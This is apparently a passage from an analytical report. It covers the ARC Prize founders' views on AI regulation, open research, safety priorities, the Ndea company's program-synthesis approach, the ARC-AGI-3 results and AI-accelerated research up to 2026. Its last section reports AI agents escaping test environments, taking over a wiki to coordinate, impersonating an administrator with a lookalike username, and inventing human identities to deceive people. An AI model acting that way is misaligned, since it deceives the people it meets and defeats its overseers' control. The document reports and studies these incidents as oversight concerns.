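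Other states were mostly regulating what AI systems produce or how people use them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites Utah, which requires generative AI to disclose that it is not human, and Colorado, which requires developers and users of high-risk systems to prevent discrimination. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) reported his objection that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings.

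Chollet has no well-known position on SB 1047. His account of manipulation gives some support to regulating how AI is used, because a feed algorithm that costs far less than $100 million to train can influence millions of people, and the bill would not have covered it. But he could want rules for both harmful uses and dangerous models, so his worry about feeds doesn't show that he opposed the bill. Knoop's remark that AGI would arrive in steps also concerns deployment, but it is too general to show whether he would support or oppose any particular law.

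Regulating how AI is used works best when the authorities can identify the user and correct the harm afterwards. It is less suited to a model that does damage during testing, or one that anybody can download and use in secret. Rules for models can take effect earlier, but regulators need a way to identify the dangerous ones, and training cost is an imperfect guide. The founders were hoping for new ideas that would make AI learn far more efficiently. If such an idea led to an AGI that cost $10 million to train, it would have fallen below SB 1047's threshold.

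### Open research and the case for restricting it

The founders were much more explicit about secrecy in research. In June 2024 both complained to Patel that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their work. Knoop said that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 gave no technical detail and that Google's paper on Gemini did not explain how the model handled long inputs. Open sharing had produced the transformer, the neural network design behind LLMs, and then LLMs. He thought the laboratories were betting that one of them would make the next breakthrough alone, even though the internet and open-source software had shown that a large open community innovates better.

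Chollet blamed OpenAI for the change, and this was one reason he said the company had delayed AGI by five to ten years. He said that around 2015 a thousandth as many people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. He also said that large laboratories had tried the ARC puzzles, done badly and published nothing. If so, other researchers missed useful evidence about which methods fail.

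The ARC Prize put this belief into practice by requiring winners to publish their methods. The first year's money included a $500,000 grand prize and $100,000 for progress, split equally between the best scores and the paper that best explained how its method worked. Because Knoop expected the contest to last for years, he planned to spend the months between rounds spreading the best methods so that every team would start the next round from the same level.

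Neither man discussed safety in that exchange, but there is a serious safety argument against sharing everything. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, breaks the risk from powerful AI into a series of conditional probabilities. One is the chance that, without major changes in regulation, someone on Earth will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. Another is the chance that existing defences would protect people anyway.

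The chance that someone misuses the technology in this way depends heavily on how many people have access to it. If each group with access independently has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about 1% with ten groups and 63% with a thousand. Openness could also improve the defences, since more people could study the system and find its flaws. But that helps only if they can find and apply a remedy before somebody does serious harm, and nobody can withdraw a method after publishing it.

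The founders wanted the prize to produce ideas that lead to AGI. A program that solves coloured-grid puzzles is harmless in itself, but the better the prize works, the stronger the argument for checking a winning idea before releasing it. Chollet's earlier concern about manipulation is a reason to prefer openness, because companies that keep the most powerful AI secret have more of the unchecked influence he warned about in 2018 and 2019. Confidential inspection by outsiders might reduce both risks. So might publishing most results and withholding a few dangerous ones, though someone would have to decide which results are dangerous.

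### Would safety work matter less if LLMs are a dead end?

If Chollet is right that scaling up LLMs won't produce AGI, safety work may look less urgent. AGI would probably be further off, and researchers would know little about what it will look like. Safety researchers who study LLMs might be preparing for the wrong system, and the money spent on their work could save lives now, for instance by buying mosquito nets.

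The best reply is that an AGI that had the wrong aims and could do science, run companies and persuade people better than any human would be just as dangerous if it were built without LLMs. I. J. Good wrote about controlling such machines in 1965, long before LLMs existed. The failure of LLMs to reach AGI also wouldn't show that AGI is far away.

The value of safety work depends roughly on the chance that AGI arrives in the relevant period, the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and how much today's work would reduce the chance of that catastrophe. Chollet's view of LLMs lowers the first and probably the third, but has little bearing on the second. If, for example, it cuts the chance of AGI within 20 years from 50% to 20% and halves the amount of today's research that will still be useful, the value of that research falls by 80%. But if AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe,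 the overall risk is still 2%, which is very high when everybody's life is at stake.

These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest changing the mix of safety work more than abandoning it. Detailed study of how LLMs work inside would lose much of its value. Agreements between laboratories, government inspections and research on how brains learn would lose less, because they don't depend on LLMs becoming AGI. The founders were also trying to bring AGI about sooner. If the ARC Prize had produced the breakthrough they wanted, safety researchers would have had less time to adapt to a kind of AI that few of them had studied.

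## 2025 and 2026: Ndea's AGI goal and the founders' views as AI advanced

### A factory for inventions

In its mission text on Y Combinator's site, Ndea presents AGI as a way to speed up science. The company credits science with relieving famine, plague and illiteracy, and says faster progress now depends on "AI capable of independent invention and discovery". Beyond building AGI, Ndea wants to run a "factory for rapid scientific advancement" that would invent things and sell them, "for the benefit of all current and future generations". Its examples include drug discovery, sustainable energy and robotics, though it expects the most exciting discoveries in fields nobody can imagine yet.

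This text contains nothing about risk, alignment or safeguards, but it is only a few paragraphs of company copy, so the omission doesn't show that Ndea lacks a safety policy. A factory like this would need one, because a system that can design a medicine could probably also design a poison, and somebody has to decide what it must not invent. Whether everyone benefits also depends on who owns the factory and what they charge. Chollet's old worry about companies with unchecked influence would apply to any company that owned such a factory, including Ndea.

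The launch publicity is also hard to reconcile with Chollet's argument about bottlenecks. In 2017 and 2019 he argued that some bottleneck always appears, but the headline of VentureBeat's *Forget Nvidia* (2025) described Ndea's goal as AI that keeps improving on its own with "no bottlenecks in sight". He could hold both views if Ndea's system removed one bottleneck, such as the need for ever more training data, and then ran into another. The headline alone doesn't show whether he meant this or no bottlenecks at all.

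The design does involve some self-improvement. According to The Decoder, Chollet's planned system would identify useful new building blocks as it solved problems and add them to a library for later use. In the earlier example of a language with 150 operations, a ten-step program is far too long to find by trying every combination. But if the system has already saved two five-step routines, and a new problem needs one followed by the other, the solution is only two steps long. With 152 operations, there are 23,104 two-step programs to check.

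This is recursive self-improvement in the plain sense, because each solution can make later ones easier to find. But a growing library also makes the search harder. A library of 10,000 entries allows 100 million two-step programs and a trillion three-step ones, so a system that saved everything would make its useful routines hard to find. Its neural network would have to get better at choosing among entries as the library grew. The arithmetic alone doesn't show whether the gains would compound or fade.

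Chollet also said at the launch that the world "deserves every possible direct, unique attempt to build AGI", SiliconANGLE reported. That makes sense if the main danger is that everybody pursues the same dead end, but less sense if it is that somebody builds AGI carelessly, because more attempts mean more chances for that to happen.

### Would short, readable programs be safer?

Ndea is trying to develop a learning method that Chollet calls "symbolic descent". It would improve a short program, whereas gradient descent adjusts a neural network's numbers. This is difficult because replacing one instruction can make a good program useless, while a small change to one of a network's numbers usually changes the output only slightly. As a result, the search often can't reach a better program through a series of small improvements.

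If the method worked, the results might be easier to check than an LLM. Case and Danger say that humans can read all of their puzzle solver's reasoning, and they argue that more symbolic AI would improve security and help prevent a concentration of power. In the earlier example, a system that should recommend accurate articles learns to recommend anything with a long list of references. That mistake could be spread across millions of numbers in a neural network, but in a short program it might be a single line, "recommend if there are more than 30 references", which a reviewer could spot before anybody used the system.

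This advantage only helps when the reviewer wants to fix the problem. The instruction "Show each user the post most likely to change their vote" is also clear, but a government that wanted to manipulate its citizens would be satisfied with it.

Ndea's programs might not be fully readable either, since the company wants to combine them with neural networks. Anyone can understand an instruction to send help "if the person is in distress", but if a network decides who is in distress, the difficult judgement is still hidden inside it. The growing library is also a problem, because if the system adds 1,000 routines a day and a reviewer can check 80, most of the library will soon be code that no person has read. Programmers miss serious mistakes even in code that people wrote to be read.

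Efficiency also has both benefits and risks. Case and Danger's solver needs only 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, so people without a data centre can run and study it. That is a good defence against a few companies controlling AI. But if a dangerous system needed as little computing power, it would be very hard to keep it away from people who wanted to misuse it.

### A shorter timeline and ARC-AGI-3

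In 2025 Chollet cut his estimate of the time left until AGI from about ten years to about five, and in March 2026 he still expected it around 2030. Knoop may not share this forecast. It left only about four years to prepare for AGI, which weakens any reassurance that some people may have drawn from Chollet's doubts about LLMs.

AI systems had been getting better at the founders' own tests. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and that the best reached 24% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They thought the year's defining theme was the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises a program for one puzzle. This is a much weaker kind of self-improvement than Ndea is planning, because the loop can improve the answer to one puzzle without making the system better at solving others.

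ARC-AGI-3, released in the spring of 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work them out and plan. At launch, the best score among leading AI systems was 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). About six months later, on 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it.

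ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other is an adapter that uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With the adapter |
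|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra did better with no extra reasoning and a good memory than with maximum reasoning and only its notes. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The human figures came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for puzzle skill.

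The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models from different companies. Many people saw Astra's 99.9% compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. There is a good case for using the adapter to compare models with humans, because a person playing one of these games doesn't forget everything except their written notes after each move.

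Chollet had already accepted the principle behind the adapter when OpenAI disputed Sol's score. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that he objected to harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings open to all of a company's customers. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra did not do.

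The founders were impressed but did not agree with OpenAI that AGI had arrived. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. ARC Prize's post, which both men reviewed before publication, describes Astra as a step change in what leading models can do while "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize had already warned at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

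Chollet also admitted that his forecast had been too slow, according to a commenter in kibae's discussion thread *GPT-6 Astra*. The commenter quoted him as saying that he had expected a leading model to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it, but that progress had been about twice as fast. He thought the speed of progress would "surprise a lot of people". The quotation is second-hand and doesn't include a new date for AGI. Faster progress on one benchmark doesn't justify halving the time left until his 2030 estimate.

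Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence gives another reason for caution. It treats intelligence as skill divided by built-in knowledge and experience combined. Counting actions measures the experience a player needs inside the game, but it leaves out what the player already knew. Astra had already undergone an enormous amount of training, so it could need fewer actions than a person and still be less efficient by his full measure. People also bring plenty of prior knowledge.

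Astra's notes are relevant to Ndea's technical bet. For each game, the model invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has campaigned for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he complained that outsiders did not know how the system worked, which made it harder to anticipate new risks. Astra scored best with the adapter, which preserves reasoning that even ARC Prize could not see. So an AI's symbols can be readable while much of the process that produces them remains hidden.

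The result also makes Ndea's separate approach look less necessary, though it doesn't show that the approach is wrong. Chollet claimed in 2024 that scaling up deep learning would not produce AGI by itself. If the large laboratories are getting their models to write and use programs, they may be adding what he thought was missing. Outsiders don't know how Astra works, so they can't tell how much of its success came from scale.

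### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

Chollet drew on human science for his claim that progress stays roughly linear. By late 2026, AI research itself had provided some evidence. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, described companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as working to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* sets out three conditions for an intelligence explosion: AI must be able to keep improving itself, each round must bring a bigger gain than the last, and friction must not gradually use up the gains. The article predicts large and disruptive changes within a few years, but with an overall trend that looks more linear than exponential. This view is close to Chollet's.

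Anthropic said in May 2026 that its Claude model had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software, but a laboratory can produce more code without making discoveries any faster. Chollet made the same point about science on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he treated the number of published papers as a measure of the resources science consumes rather than its progress.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure progress more directly in a report that Anthropic commissioned. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help, with substantial uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra year's worth of progress, Anthropic would have made 1.2 years' worth without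 the help, so AI raised the pace by about two thirds.

This matters for the disagreement between Chollet and Yudkowsky about whether human brains hold AI research back. Suppose research consists of some work that AI can speed up and some that it can't, done one after the other. For the pace to rise by two thirds, the first kind must have taken up at least 40% of the original time, even if AI made it instantaneous. METR's estimate therefore implies that human work was a significant constraint, contrary to what Chollet wrote in 2017. But the estimate is uncertain, and Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public.

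If METR is roughly right, progress at Anthropic accelerated, partly because of AI. That counts against a simple version of Chollet's claim, though the evidence comes from one company. It doesn't yet show an explosion, because progress could continue steadily at the new pace. If Anthropic again makes two years' worth of progress next year, measured by the old pace, its progress will be faster than before but still linear. Chollet would find it much harder to explain four years' worth next year and eight the year after.

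ARC Prize, the founders' benchmark organisation, wrote in its post on Astra that it was exploring how to test recursive self-improvement in future benchmarks. This is consistent with what Chollet told Fridman in 2019, when he said such improvement was real and disputed only that it would explode. A good test would have to follow several rounds of improvement and check whether the gains were growing or shrinking.

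### Losing control without an explosion

Some of the trouble in 2026 did not depend on the answer to this question. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Moody described AI agents that had escaped their test environments and taken unauthorised actions online. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They impersonated one of its administrators with an account name that swapped a Latin letter for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to deceive people.

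None of this required AGI or runaway self-improvement. It shows that people can lose control of agents on a small scale, far short of an extinction risk, while progress is still gradual. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the problem could become worse if AI systems build their own successors, because the methods for securing and monitoring them would matter much more. The same would be true of Ndea's system if it could keep rewriting its own library.

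ARC Prize did look for this kind of behaviour. When it let Astra run its own code in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), it saw no sign that the model was trying to break out. The check was useful, but it covered one model playing games and can't show how Ndea would test a more general system.

Neither founder has a well-known position on the break-ins or on the bills to regulate advanced AI that members of Congress proposed in 2026. Knoop argued in 2024 that AGI would arrive in steps, which would give society many chances to examine it. The wiki incident is a difficult case for that argument because even gradual progress gives outsiders little time to respond if companies don't disclose the warning signs. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for many months before the public did.
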